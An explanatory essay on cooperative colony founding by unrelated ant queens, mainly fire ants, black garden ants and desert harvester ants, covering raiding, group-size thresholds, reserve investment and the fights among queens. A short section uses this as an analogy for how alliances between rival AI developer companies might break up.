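# Cooperating Unrelated Ant Queens as a Model for Temporary Alliances among Rival AI Developers

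## What do cooperating ant queens do?

In some ant species, unrelated queens start a nest together, raise their first workers, and then usually fight until only one queen is alive. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, also form alliances with direct rivals, in which they coordinate or share something of value while remaining separate competitors. Would these alliances also break up once the danger that brought the partners together has passed?

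### From the mating flight to the last queen

The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, is a common European species that nests in the soil. Each mature colony has a single queen. On a few summer days, winged queens and males leave their home nests to mate. *Colony co-founding in ants is an active process by queens* (Aron and Deneubourg, 2020) describes gatherings of thousands of them, from many colonies, that last only a few hours. Each mated queen then lands in an unfamiliar place, sheds or tears off her wings, and searches on foot for a small burrow in open soil or under a stone. Predators, hunger, disease and drying out kill most foundresses, as newly mated queens starting a colony are called. In some ant species, as many as 99 per cent of attempts fail. A queen who has found no shelter after a day will probably die.

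Most black garden ant queens settle alone. Biologists call founding a colony this way haplometrosis. The other queens end up in a burrow with one to four companions, and founding a colony together is called pleometrosis.

The founding phase runs from the digging of the nest to the emergence of the first adult workers. For most of it, the queens stay in a sealed chamber and eat nothing from outside. According to *Cooperation among unrelated individuals* (Bernasconi and Strassmann 1999), a review of two decades of work on the subject, each queen lives on her stored fat and protein, and on glycogen from digesting her wing muscles, which she will never need again. She feeds the larvae from the same reserves, either by regurgitating or by laying trophic eggs, which cannot develop and serve only as food. A queen who gives more to the common brood therefore has less left for herself.

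Brütsch, Avril and Chapuisat (2017), in *No evidence for social immunity in co-founding queen associations*, collected black garden ant queens in Lausanne after a July flight and kept them in test tubes, alone, in pairs or in fours. In the nests they did not expose to a fungus, the first workers emerged between day 43 and day 51.

Once the workers emerge, they open the nest and bring in food, so the colony's growth no longer depends on the queens' body reserves. Neighbouring young colonies do the same, and the colonies begin raiding each other for brood. One colony takes another's eggs, larvae and pupae, and the losing colony's workers often follow the brood to the winner's nest. Colonies with more workers win more of these raids, which is the main benefit queens gain by founding a nest together.

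It is also when the queens, who have shown little open aggression until now, begin to kill one another. In the black garden ant only one survives, and she takes over the whole brood, including the workers whose mothers have just died. Teggers, Deegener and Libbrecht (2021), in *Fecundity determines the outcome of founding queen associations in ants*, explain that the losers gain nothing because a young colony produces only workers. Fertile males and new queens come later, when the colony is mature. A queen who mothered half of the first workers and then lost the fight therefore leaves no fertile offspring.

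The red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, goes through the same stages faster. It came to the United States from Brazil, and biologists have studied its cooperative founding more closely than that of any other species. In *Colony Founding by Pleometrosis in the Fire Ant, Solenopsis invicta*, Tschinkel and Howard (1983) followed it on cleared building sites in Florida. Mating flights usually take place on a warm morning after a day of heavy rain. By mid-afternoon most of the mated queens have landed and shed their wings, and by nightfall they are well into digging. They close the entrance once they have dug much of the tunnel and chamber. About 25 days later the first workers appear and the surplus queens start to die. Tschinkel and Howard thought the workers killed them, but later experiments reviewed by Bernasconi and Strassmann suggest that the queens themselves do most of the killing.

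### How common joint founding is

In most ant species, a queen starts her colony alone. Bernasconi and Strassmann count about a dozen genera in which queens found colonies together. These genera belong to three subfamilies, the Myrmicinae (which include fire ants and harvester ants), the Dolichoderinae, and the Formicinae (which include the black garden ant). A more recent review, *Non-kin Cooperation in Ants* (2021), adds the Ponerinae, which means joint founding occurs in all four of the largest subfamilies. Although the species that do this don't form a single branch of the family tree, they are all territorial, workers from their mature colonies destroy new nests, and the new nests compete with each other. This suggests that hostile neighbours, more than common descent, explain joint founding.

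How often queens found colonies together varies widely. In the black garden ant, groups of two to five queens start about 18 to 25 per cent of new colonies. In the fire ant, groups started an average of 48 per cent of nests over seven mating flights, with up to 17 queens in one nest. For the desert harvester ant *Messor pergandei*, Bernasconi and Strassmann give a range of 42 to 94 per cent and a largest group of 28, although at some sites every queen founds alone. Aron and Deneubourg suspect that the figure for the black garden ant is low because its queens seldom meet, since pairs offered two empty chambers in the laboratory nearly always settled in the same one.

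Sometimes all the queens who founded a colony together survive and stay on in the mature colony, an arrangement called primary polygyny. It is rare among species with joint founding, but it occurs in some populations of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus*.

### Why kinship cannot explain it

Ants are the textbook case of cooperation within a family. A worker raises her mother's offspring instead of her own, and the standard explanation is that she shares genes with the brood she raises. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton put this into a formula. A helpful act can spread by natural selection when

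rB > C

where B is the number of extra offspring that the recipient gains, C is the number that the helper gives up, and r is their relatedness, the degree to which the two share genes beyond the population average. Biologists call the offspring that an animal has itself its direct fitness. Indirect fitness is what it gains through the offspring of relatives, and the term rB measures exactly that.

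The smaller r is, the larger B must be. Suppose that a queen who feeds another queen's larvae has one fewer offspring of her own as a result. If the two queens are full sisters, r is 0.75 (higher than in humans, because an ant father passes the same genes to every daughter), and the rule favors feeding the larvae if the other queen gains more than 1.33 offspring. If r is 0.03, the other queen must gain more than 33. If r is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero however large B is, so the rule becomes 0 > C. C must then be negative, which means that the queen must have more offspring of her own by helping than by not helping.

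A queen benefits from joining a group if it brings her more offspring on average than founding a colony alone, even counting the chance of a violent death. Bernasconi and Strassmann add that the winner must not be certain when the group forms, because a queen who was bound to lose would gain nothing by joining, however well the colony did afterwards.

All of this depends on the queens being unrelated. To test that, Hagen, Smith and Rissing (1988), in *Genetic Relatedness Among Co-foundresses of Two Desert Ants*, collected whole groups of foundresses in Arizona, ground up the queens, and used an electric current to pull their enzymes through a gel-like plate. Different variants of a gene make enzymes that travel at different speeds. If the queens in one nest were sisters, they would share variants more often than queens from different nests. In *Messor pergandei* (then called *Veromessor*),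 four of the 18 readable genes had more than one variant, and together those four gave a relatedness of 0.03 across 31 nests. In the leaf-cutter ant *Acromyrmex versicolor*, the estimate was −0.12 across 26 nests. Hagen and colleagues attributed the negative value to small groups and uneven gene frequencies, and did not take it as evidence that queens avoid their kin.

The methods are old and the estimates are rough. The leaf-cutter result rests on a single gene, and the four harvester ant genes, taken one at a time, gave values from −0.12 to 0.17. These data can't distinguish zero relatedness from very slight relatedness, but the estimates are far below 0.75, and Bernasconi and Strassmann cite a similar result for a third species, *Polyrhachis moesta*. The finding is unsurprising because queens from many colonies are mixed together when they land after the mating flight, so a queen is unlikely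 to land next to her sister.

Paper wasp queens also found nests in groups, but the members are usually close relatives. Strassmann (1989), in *Altruism and relatedness at colony foundation in social insects*, noted that rigid dominance hierarchies form among the related wasps but not among the unrelated ants. Hamilton's rule offers a reason for this difference. A low-ranking wasp who lays few eggs still gains through her sister's offspring, whereas a low-ranking ant queen, unrelated to her nestmates, would gain nothing from her rank and has no reason to accept it.

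### Alike but unrelated

Several times, evolution has joined formerly independent parts into a lasting union. Biologists call these events major transitions. In 1997, the evolutionary biologist David Queller divided them into two groups. A fraternal transition unites like, related parts, such as the cells of an animal's body, which all descend from one fertilised egg, carry the same genes, and at first benefited simply from being numerous. An egalitarian transition unites unlike, unrelated parts. The complex cell arose this way when one single-celled organism engulfed another of a different kind and the two came to depend on each other, each doing something the other could not.

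*Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, a set of lecture slides by Queller, lists what starts each kind of union and what limits conflict within it. Cooperation among founding queens is not a major transition and is not on the list, but comparing the two shows what the queens lack.

| Union | Partners | Early advantage | What holds conflict down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraternal (the cells of a body) | Alike, related | Economies of scale | Kinship |
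| Egalitarian (the complex cell) | Unlike, unrelated | Division of labour | Mutual dependence |
| Founding queens | Alike, unrelated | Economies of scale | Need for each other's body reserves, until workers can forage |

The queens are alike, as cells in a body are, so a second queen mostly brings more of what the colony already has. Some queens divide the work, and one may dig more while another tends the brood, but in most of these species any queen could do all of it alone. The queens are also unrelated, like the partners in the complex cell, so the survivor loses no shared genes when the others die. Neither shared genes nor complementary skills hold them together. They depend on each other for a few weeks, but only for more of what each already provides, which foraging workers can also supply.

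*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) distinguishes potential conflict from actual conflict. Potential conflict exists whenever different outcomes would maximize the inclusive fitness of different group members, and it becomes actual conflict when it appears in their behaviour, for instance as fighting. Founding queens are in potential conflict from the evening they close the nest, since each does best if she is the survivor. Bourke also separates the formation of a group from the processes that keep it stable afterwards. The queens do form groups, but in most species nothing keeps those groups stable, and *Non-kin Cooperation in Ants* even suggests that these associations could be called competitive instead of cooperative.

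### The argument by analogy

The argument for expecting the same of AI developers is an inference from ants to companies, which biology cannot settle. It has four premises.

1. The partners are similar in kind and unrelated, so none of them gains merely because another does well.
2. A shared threat, a danger that lowers the expected payoff of every partner and that they can reduce better together than alone, makes them cooperate.
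3. At some point each partner stops needing the others.
4. From then on, one partner can take the whole prize.
5. Therefore the alliance ends.

For most ant species with joint founding, all four premises and the conclusion are true. Premise 4 matters more than it may seem to, because partners who no longer need each other could simply tolerate each other or part. They have a reason to fight only if there is a prize that one of them can seize. For the queens, that prize is the colony, with its workers and all its future offspring, and the rivals for it share the same nest.

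Under Premise 3, the queens' alliance ends while their common enemy is still there, which also sets the premise apart from the usual worry that alliances last only as long as the common enemy does. Young colonies raid one another after their workers have opened the nests, around the time the queens inside begin to fight. In fire ants, raiding can wipe out more than 90 per cent of nests. But each queen no longer needs the others, because the workers they raised together now defend the nest. If the analogy holds, an alliance among AI developers could also fail while the danger was still at its height, as soon as one partner believed that it could cope alone.

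## Why does a queen join her rivals?

A queen who founds a colony with three equally strong rivals has a three in four chance of dying in the final fight, even if the colony thrives. A lone queen faces no such fight. Joining is worthwhile only if the group improves her prospects by more than the fight worsens them.

### What a group gains

Several queens together have more body reserves than one, and can usually produce more workers. In the laboratory, pairs of black garden ant queens produced more workers than lone queens, and produced them sooner. Groups of desert harvester ant queens opened their nests nine days earlier than lone queens did, according to Bernasconi and Strassmann.

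These workers matter most in brood raids. At first, the nests usually rob each other, until all the brood is in one of them. Workers who join the winners leave their mother behind, and some help carry their own colony's brood across. The captured brood matures into workers for the colony that took it. Adams and Tschinkel (1995), in *Density-Dependent Competition in Fire Ants*, mention one raid among at least 80 colonies that left only two. Raiding lasts the first few weeks after the workers emerge. By ten weeks, neighbouring colonies no longer tolerate each other's workers, and they fight over food and foraging trails instead.

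Extra workers alone are enough to give a colony of desert harvester ants an advantage in raids, at least in the laboratory. To test whether groups win because of their numbers, researchers gave extra workers to the colonies of lone queens shortly before a raid, and those colonies then won more often.

Groups also cope better with two other dangers. The first is that a fire ant queen who has lost her brood may try to take over a neighbour's nest. In laboratory tests, such usurpers had less success against three resident queens than against one, regardless of the number of workers, so the queens themselves must provide part of the defence. The second danger is an attack by a mature colony. In one field experiment that Bernasconi and Strassmann review, fire ant queens in pairs were more likely than lone queens to survive such attacks until their own workers emerged, but queens in groups of four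 were not.

Some benefits depend on how a species lives. The weaver ant *Oecophylla smaragdina* builds its nest by binding leaves together with silk from its larvae. Several queens can pull leaves into place, but a lone queen can only bind leaves that already overlap. A head start may also help a colony much later. Fire ant colonies that began with ten queens produced winged males and queens 60 per cent earlier than colonies that began with one, although the mature colonies did not differ significantly in size.

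### Too many queens

Beyond a certain group size, an additional queen reduces the number of workers. In *Resource Allocation, Brood Production and Cannibalism during Colony Founding*, Tschinkel (1993) put fire ant queens into plaster blocks in groups of one, two, four, seven and ten, and buried 600 of these nests at a sunny site and a shady site. After 30 to 40 days he dug them up and counted the brood. Nests with four to seven queens held the most, and nests with ten held fewer. Output per queen fell steadily as groups grew.

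Tschinkel described the decline with a formula, which in simplified notation is

N = Q × N₁ × e^(−sc)

where N is the total brood, Q is the number of queens, and N₁ is the brood that a lone queen rears. The term c measures crowding. It is zero for a lone queen and grows with each queen who joins. The number s expresses how sensitive the brood is to crowding. If s were zero, four queens would rear exactly four times as much as one. Since s is greater than zero, every added queen multiplies the total by a little more of herself and a little less of everyone, and in large groups the second effect wins. Tschinkel estimated s at 0.14 in the shade and 0.25 in the sun, so the same crowding cost more brood at the sunny site.

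In a laboratory experiment, the number of eggs rose almost in proportion to the number of queens, but many of the young then disappeared. Between day 7 and day 14, lone queens lost 44 per cent of their developing brood and groups of ten lost 88 per cent. Tschinkel thought the queens had probably eaten the missing brood.

Bernasconi and Strassmann found the same peak at medium group sizes in five species from different genera. The desert harvester ant is an exception to the decline in output per queen. Johnson (2020) reports in *Desiccation limits recruitment in the pleometrotic desert seed‐harvester ant Veromessor pergandei* that its queens each rear the same number of workers in groups of up to five.

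So in most of these species, four queens produce more workers than one queen, but fewer than four times as many. Joining could still be the better choice, because that depends on how often the colony survives, and a colony with twice the workers might survive far more than twice as often.

### The n-times threshold

Suppose that a lone queen's colony succeeds with probability p₁ and a colony of n queens with probability pₙ. Only one of the n queens will be alive to benefit. If all of them are equally likely to win the fight, each has a chance of pₙ/n. Joining therefore pays when

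pₙ/n > p₁, or equivalently pₙ > n × p₁

*Effects of Foundress Number on Brood Raids and Queen Survival* (Adams and Tschinkel, 1995) states the condition in this second form, that a colony of n queens must succeed more than n times as often as a colony of one. It is not enough for larger colonies to beat smaller ones. If the queens are unequal, their average chance of success is still pₙ/n, but each queen has her own condition for joining. A queen who wins the fight with probability w should join when w × pₙ > p₁.

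The two conditions can differ widely, as an invented example shows. If lone queens succeed 5 per cent of the time, the threshold for a group of four is 4 × 5 = 20 per cent. In this example, colonies of four queens succeed 28 per cent of the time, well above that threshold.

| Queen | Chance of winning the fight | Chance of heading a successful colony |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | No fight | 5% |
| In a group of four equals | 25% | 7% |
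| A strong queen in a group of four | 40% | 11.2% |
| A weak queen in a group of four | 10% | 2.8% |

The weak queen would have done better alone because her chance of winning was below the break-even point of 5/28, or about 18 per cent. Any queen below that point loses by joining, even though the group benefits its members on average.

The threshold also limits where joint founding can evolve. No colony can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, so joining a group of four can benefit a queen on average only if lone queens succeed less than 25 per cent of the time. If they succeed more often than that, no advantage in raiding could be large enough. Most lone queens fail, so a group could succeed several times as often.

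### Putting fire ants to the test

Adams and Tschinkel tested the threshold in Florida. They gathered fire ant queens after mating flights in 1992 and 1993, sorted them at random into groups of one to four, and kept them in test tubes until the first workers emerged. They then placed the young colonies in a watered field they had cleared of mature colonies, and watched for raids. They ran four field experiments this way and a fifth experiment in the laboratory.

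The most direct test set two colonies against each other. Adams and Tschinkel painted the queens to identify them and planted 203 pairs of nests, with the two nests in each pair 5 centimetres apart. One nest in each pair had a lone queen, and the other had one, two or four queens. Two to three days later they dug up the nests to see whose queens had survived. A raid with a clear result had occurred in 101 pairs.

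Exactly one side wins such a contest, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100 per cent. The condition pₙ > n × p₁ becomes pₙ > n/(n + 1). Two queens together must win more than two thirds of their contests against a lone queen, and four queens must win more than four fifths.

| Contest | Wins for the group | Wins needed | Survival per queen in the group | Survival of the lone queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
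| Two queens against one | 23 of 35 (66%) | More than 67% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Four queens against one | 30 of 31 (97%) | More than 80% | 24.2% | 3.2% |

The survival figures for groups already account for the later fight, which only one queen can survive. Pairs won more often than lone queens, but not twice as often, so a queen gained nothing by founding with one partner. But in groups of four, each queen's chance of survival was more than seven times that of a neighboring lone queen.

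Another experiment gave a similar result for pairs. On each of 12 plots, Adams and Tschinkel planted ten single-queen colonies and ten two-queen colonies, spaced either 20 or 60 centimetres apart. After three to four days they found 31 colonies with live queens and workers, and 20 of these had a queen from a pair. Across the two experiments, pairs accounted for 43 of the 66 surviving colonies, or 65 per cent, which is very close to the two thirds at which joining makes no difference. With so few colonies, the results can't rule out a small gain or loss from joining.

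Worker numbers explain some of the contrast between pairs and fours. Colonies with two queens started with an average of 14.6 workers against 9.9 for their lone opponents, while colonies with four queens had a lead of almost 14 workers. But pairs that beat lone queens had no greater lead than pairs that lost to them, so something besides worker numbers must have decided many of these raids.

### Queens who move house

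After some raids, a queen who had lost her brood and workers left her nest, entered the one where the brood now lay, and replaced the queen there. Adams and Tschinkel put the frequency at nearly 30 per cent of raids in one place and at 40.6 per cent of contests in another. In the contests between four queens and one, 12 queens moved in this way. A lone queen survived only one of those contests, so nearly all of them must have come from groups of four. Part of the groups' advantage therefore came from queens who took over the other nest, and a count of which nest won the raid would have missed it.

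Adams and Tschinkel tested in the laboratory why a queen can succeed by moving into a rival's nest. They put 80 queens in separate cups of soil, each with her workers. They gave each colony the brood and workers of another queen, as if it had won a raid, and then released a second queen into the cup. In half of the cups she was the mother of the captured workers, and in the rest she was a stranger to every ant there. Mothers displaced the resident queen in 13 of the 37 cases that left a single surviving queen, and strangers did so in only 2 of 37.

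A worker who abandons her mother after a lost raid may see her again, and by joining the winners she improves her mother's chance of taking over. Adams and Tschinkel suggest that a queen with more daughters in the captured workforce might do better still, which would be another advantage of founding in groups. In their data, however, invaders with relatively more workers were no more successful.

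### Alliances and the danger outside

Success in raiding matters only if raids are common. To study the effect of density, Adams and Tschinkel planted 2,284 single-queen colonies at spacings from about 13 to 120 centimetres. No colonies took part in raids at the widest spacing, but 68.5 per cent did at the closest.

The number of queens per nest also affected how often colonies raided each other. In the largest experiment of the paper on foundress number, Adams and Tschinkel planted 16 colonies on each of 30 plots, with one, two or four queens in every nest and 30 or 60 centimetres between nests. Raids were more common when nests were closer and when each had more queens, and the two factors together accounted for 78 per cent of the variation between plots. A likely reason is that a raid begins whenever workers discover another young colony, and more workers make more discoveries.

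How evenly the queens were spread among nests made no detectable difference to the share of colonies that raided. On each of ten plots, Adams and Tschinkel placed 32 queens in 16 nests, either with two in every nest or with one in half the nests and three in the other half. On the even plots 42.5 per cent of colonies raided, compared with 47.5 per cent on the mixed plots, a difference that could be due to chance.

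So alliances made competition outside the nest harsher, in that larger alliances brought more raids when nests were the same distance apart. Every plot in the large experiment had 16 nests, so a plot with four queens per nest had four times as many queens as a plot with one. In nature, the same number of queens could gather in fewer nests, which would lie farther apart and therefore have fewer raids. The experiment cannot show whether a fixed number of queens would raid more or less by grouping together.

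The value of joining also depends on what the neighbours do. If two nests of the same kind raid each other, symmetry means each must win half the time on average, and we can combine this with the measured results to make a comparison.

| A queen's chance of surviving a raid between two nests | Neighbour is a lone queen | Neighbours are four queens |
|---|---|---|
| She founds alone | 50% | 3.2% |
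| She founds with three others | 24.2% | 12.5% |

A queen would do better alone if her neighbour were alone, but better in a group of four if her neighbours were a group of four, though still much worse than if everyone had stayed alone. These figures indicate only the direction of the effect, because real raids can draw in dozens of nests, and a lone queen's chance in such a raid would be far below half even if all her neighbours were alone too. But they bear on Premise 2 of the argument by analogy, that a shared threat makes the partners cooperate, because much of the threat to fire ant queens consists of other queens who have cooperated for the same reason.

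Adams and Tschinkel infer that joining other queens is the better strategy above some density of queens, and that founding alone is better below it. They doubt that raiding fully explains joint founding. Most queens probably land where mature colonies already live, and attacks by those colonies may kill more queens than raids do. Fire ants are also less abundant along roadsides in their native Brazil than in the south-eastern United States, so raiding is unlikely to have favoured joint founding more strongly in Brazil than in Florida. In their view, groups have several other advantages, and raiding occasionally adds one more.

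### A dispute in the desert

In the laboratory, groups of desert harvester ant queens (*Veromessor pergandei*) win more raids than lone queens, but field evidence on the species is contradictory. David Pfennig compared colonies with one and two queens at a site in central Arizona and found no difference in how many survived or how long they lasted. In 1995 he concluded that competition among young colonies did not explain why these queens join one another. Joseph Raczkowski later compared colonies with one and three queens at the same site and found that more of the three-queen colonies survived, and that they lasted longer.

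Part of the dispute was whether young colonies of this species raid each other in the wild, because for years no one had seen them do so outside the laboratory. Raczkowski (2002), in *Field evidence of advantage of pleometrosis in Messor pergandei*, reported that they do, and that colonies with several queens won most of these raids against colonies with one.

The two results may both be right. Fire ants showed no benefit for pairs but a large one for groups of four, so a benefit could also appear in the desert species when a group grows from two queens to three. Johnson points out that groups of the desert species regularly contain three to seven queens or more, so both field studies tested unusually small groups. So few young colonies survive that only large samples over several years could settle the question. Better survival is also not enough by itself, because the n-times threshold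 requires colonies of three queens to succeed more than three times as often as colonies of one. Raczkowski's abstract includes no figures for this.

Johnson's own explanation starts with water. He looked for new colonies in the area in 20 years between 1991 and 2019 and found them in only four: 1991, 1992, 2001 and 2005. In all four, rainfall from January to June was well above average. Raczkowski did his fieldwork in 2001, one of the few years when young colonies could establish themselves.

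Johnson tested whether groups resist drying out better than lone queens by keeping 900 queens in bottles of soil, alone or in groups of three or five, and varying the water. Grouping improved survival most in the driest bottles. But in nature neither groups nor lone queens establish colonies in such dry years, so better survival in drought cannot be the main benefit. Johnson concludes that queens benefit from joining in wet years, when a larger first brood lets the colony dig deeper before the summer heat. He argues that lone queens produce too few workers to do this even when it rains. His rainfall records fit this account well, but they do not compare groups with lone queens in the field. That comparison still depends on Pfennig's and Raczkowski's small groups.

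### When to accept any partner

Even where joining benefits queens on average, a queen would prefer partners she can beat. In 1989 the biologist Peter Nonacs modelled when she should insist on such partners. According to Bernasconi and Strassmann's summary, the answer depends on how dangerous it is to keep searching, not on kinship. If a queen is likely to die before she finds another nest, she should join whatever nest she comes to. If searching is fairly safe, she should judge the queens already there by their competitive ability.

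In the invented example, the weak queen has a 2.8 per cent chance if she stays with her three stronger rivals and a 5 per cent chance if she founds a colony alone. But to found one alone, she must first survive on the surface until she finds or digs another nest. If her chance of surviving that long is q, her overall chance if she leaves is 5q per cent, which exceeds 2.8 only if q is above 0.56. So even she should stay when more than 44 per cent of searching queens die.

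If every queen looks for weaker partners, the weaker ones have reason to refuse. Bernasconi and Strassmann argue that queens should therefore sort themselves into groups of similar strength, in which no queen can tell who will win. In laboratory tests with *Lasius pallitarsis*, a relative of the black garden ant, heavy queens were more eager to join others, all queens preferred light partners, and light queens tended to leave when another queen joined them. These results roughly fit the model, though no one had yet shown that queens in the field favour partners of their own size.

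Black garden ant queens seem less selective about whom they join. When Aron and Deneubourg ran their two-chamber test with eight queens instead of two, all eight settled in the same chamber in 76 per cent of the trials in which every queen took shelter. By chance, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. The queens evidently attract each other, but no study had shown that their weight or condition affects which queens they join.

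Some queens may end up together because they are drawn to the same nest sites rather than to each other. In *An experimental study of pleometrotic colony founding in the fire ant*, Tschinkel (1998) found that fire ant queens are so strongly drawn to ready-made holes in the soil that the position of the holes determined where the queens ended up. Pfennig similarly proposed that desert harvester ant queens might join others simply to get underground quickly, away from predators and the dry air. Johnson doubts this because these queens spend only an hour or two on the surface in the cool season and tolerate water loss well.

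Fire ant queens also form larger groups where more of them land. This would be a sensible response to the prospect of more raids, if queens can judge how crowded an area is from how often they meet. Adams and Tschinkel caution that the pattern could equally be a by-product of crowding, since queens with a fixed willingness to join would also end up in larger groups if they met more often.

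## How do the queens compete, and when do they fight?

Founding queens groom one another, pile their eggs together and, in some species, share food. In most species, open aggression is rare until the first workers emerge. But they compete long before then, because each queen can use more or less of her own body reserves to raise a brood that only one of them will keep.

### Saving weight beside a rival

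In Tschinkel's laboratory, lone fire ant queens lost an average of 54 per cent of their weight while founding a colony, including 73 per cent of their fat. Even queens who reared no workers lost several of their about 15 milligrams, probably just by staying alive. Above that baseline, queens who lost more weight tended to produce more workers, so biologists use weight loss as a rough measure of how much a queen has invested in the brood.

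A queen with partners can conserve body weight by leaving more of the work to them, or by eating eggs. Fire ant queens eat eggs when they are in groups but not when alone. Eating a rival's egg feeds the queen and leaves the rival with one fewer offspring. Bernasconi and Strassmann list egg eating in several other species. In one group of carpenter ant queens (*Camponotus ferrugineus*) from the field, the queens stood over their own eggs and displaced each other.

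Fire ant queens in groups lose less weight than lone queens. They may be holding back, or they may have less brood to care for, because output per queen falls as groups grow. Bernasconi and Keller (1998), in *Phenotype and individual investment in cooperative foundress associations of the fire ant*, tested the two explanations separately. They kept 128 queens alone for two weeks and then gave half of them a partner. Some queens, with and without partners, received as much brood per queen as a lone queen normally rears, and the others received the smaller amount normal in a group. A week later, queens with a partner had lost 21 per cent of their weight since day 10, and lone queens had lost 26 per cent. The amount of brood made no detectable difference, so the partner's presence made the queens hold back.

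*Selfish strategies and honest signalling* (Holman, Dreier and d'Ettorre, 2010) reports a similar restraint in the black garden ant. According to Live Science's *Queen Ant Will Sacrifice Colony to Retain Throne*, the researchers kept newly mated queens alone or in groups of two or three and waited until the first brood was in cocoons. They then added cocoons to some nests and removed them from others. Compared with untouched nests, those with extra cocoons were 25 per cent less productive and those with fewer were 18 per cent more productive. Queens with plentiful brood cut back only if they had rivals in the nest.

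This makes sense if each additional worker adds less to a colony that already has many, while the reserves used to raise her would be just as useful to the queen later. Fire ant queens held back regardless of the amount of brood, while black garden ant queens adjusted to how much there was. In both species, the restraint depended on having a rival.

### The stronger queen gives less

Bernasconi and Keller also asked whether a queen holds back more if she is stronger than her partner, using head width as a measure of size. In 43 pairs of queens with equal starting weights, the queen who lost less weight usually had the wider head, with an average width of 1.41 millimetres compared with 1.39 for her partner. The greater the difference in head width, the less weight the larger queen lost. Her smaller partner did not make up for this by losing more, so pairs with unequal head widths invested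 less in the brood than equal pairs did.

Among lone queens, head width was unrelated to weight loss, so large queens seem to conserve weight only when they have a smaller rival. The partner's weight, unlike her size, had no such effect, since queens lost about as much weight beside a heavy partner as beside a light one.

Head width also predicted which queen would survive. In Bernasconi and Keller's statistical model, a head wider by 0.1 mm multiplies a queen's odds of survival by about 4.4. But the average difference within pairs was about 0.02 mm, which raises the odds by about a third. Bernasconi and Keller suggest that the smaller queen may keep feeding the brood because it is uncertain which queen will survive.

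Bernasconi, Krieger and Keller (1997), in *Unequal partitioning of reproduction and investment between cooperating queens*, found that queens who invested less had more offspring among the workers. They put fire ant queens of equal weight together in pairs, waited until one of them had died in the fighting, and used DNA to identify the mothers of about 28 workers and larvae in each of 27 colonies. For comparison, they paired lone queens of equal weight on paper and counted the brood that each had reared in her own nest.

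| The queen who lost less weight | Sharing a nest (27 pairs) | Living alone (22 pairs on paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Her share of the pair's weight loss | 44% | 44% |
| Her share of the pair's offspring | 58% | 31% |

A lone queen who lost less weight raised a smaller brood. But in a shared nest, the queen who lost less weight had more offspring than her partner, so the partner had lost more weight raising a brood that was mostly not hers. The difference in offspring was clearest among the small larvae, which came from eggs laid around the time the workers emerged. Among the adult workers alone, the difference could have been due to chance.

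Bernasconi and colleagues do not know how the stronger queen manages this, but they offer two explanations. She may eat more of her partner's eggs, which would both feed her and remove the partner's offspring. Or the weaker queen may lay a larger share of the trophic eggs. The queens spend long periods side by side, touching each other with their antennae, which may let them judge each other's strength.

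These results also bear on a dispute about why joint founding evolved. Founding queens appeared to exhaust themselves for the good of the colony, so some biologists had cited joint founding as an example of group selection, in which a trait that harms the individual spreads because groups with it outcompete groups without it. Bernasconi and Keller argue that group selection is not needed to explain joint founding, since the queens limit what they give and the stronger ones limit it most.

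Other apparent sacrifices may be less voluntary than they look. In the leaf-cutter ant *Acromyrmex versicolor*, one of the founding queens does the dangerous job of foraging outside the nest before there are any workers. An experiment found some evidence that her nestmates punish her if she stops, although biologists had previously assumed that nobody forced her.

### Does the saved weight win the fight?

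In the colonies that Bernasconi and colleagues studied, the survivors had lost 36.4 per cent of their starting weight and the losers 42.7 per cent. The survivor was the heavier queen in 21 of the 27 colonies. The weight she saved may have made her stronger in the fight.

Bernasconi and Keller tested this by changing the queens' weight directly. In one experiment, they fed one queen in each pair half a mealworm on each of two days shortly before the workers emerged. The fed queens then weighed about 2 milligrams more than their partners, yet only 10 of 26 survived. When the food was the abdomens of dead queens, 10 of 25 fed queens survived, although this food left no lasting difference in weight.

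For a larger test, Bernasconi and Keller kept some queens alone and others in groups of four. The lone queens lost more weight, as expected. The researchers then paired a lone queen with a queen from a group and waited for one to die. The queens from groups were heavier, but they won only 47 of 103 contests. A large advantage for the heavier queens would have shown up in that many contests, but a small one might not have.

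The weight a queen loses can therefore predict whether she wins without affecting the outcome. A larger queen, or one with some other strength that goes with a wide head, can save more weight by holding back during the founding phase, and the same strength makes her more likely to win afterwards. In several experiments, however, queens who started heavier survived more often, perhaps because starting weight reflects differences that a few meals cannot create.

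### Fecundity and the choice of a partner

In the black garden ant, fecundity, or how much brood a queen produces, seems to matter more than size. Larger queens tend to be slightly more fecund, so Teggers and colleagues tested the two traits separately. They counted each queen's eggs and larvae 17 days after the mating flight and measured the length of her thorax, the middle part of the body. In 35 pairs, the queens were similar in size but differed in fecundity, with the more fecund queens averaging 65.5 eggs and larvae and the others 30.5. In another 33 pairs, the queens had similar amounts of brood but differed in size. The researchers replaced each pair's brood with 25 pupae from field colonies, so that no worker could favour her mother.

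Among the pairs that differed in fecundity, 28 lost one queen, and the more fecund queen survived in 21 of them. Among the pairs that differed in size, 27 lost one queen, and the larger queen survived in 17. The second result could be due to chance, since larger queens would have had to survive in 20 of the 27 pairs for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Size may still have a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

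Laying eggs is unlikely in itself to protect a queen. Teggers and colleagues suggest that queens that lay more eggs may be healthier and so fight better, or that workers may direct their attacks at the queen that lays fewer. A queen that lays fewer eggs may also be in poor health and die from the stress of living with a healthier one.

Teggers and colleagues also found a hint that black garden ant queens select their partners. In each of 45 trials, they tethered one queen in each of two tubes with a short wire and let a third queen move between the tubes for 12 hours. The chosen queens later laid fewer eggs than the rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ in size or in how many larvae and pupae they produced.

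If queens can detect fecundity, perhaps by smell, they may be choosing partners they can beat, which would fit Nonacs's model of when queens should be selective. Teggers and colleagues give two other explanations. More fecund queens may have no interest in a partner because they can start a competitive colony alone. The trial may also have caused the difference in eggs, since joining another queen and then being separated from her could have stressed the chosen queens into laying fewer eggs.

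### What the workers do

When the first adult workers emerge, they join the conflict. If a worker's mother dies and the other queen survives, the worker spends her life raising an unrelated queen's offspring, so one would expect workers to defend their mothers.

Fire ant queens hardly fight each other. In *The dissolution of cooperative groups*, Balas and Adams (1996) set up colonies with two queens in which all the workers were daughters of one of them. The mother was no more likely to survive than the unrelated queen. Balas and Adams also separated queens with screens that only workers could pass through. The workers usually attacked and killed the queen farther from the brood.

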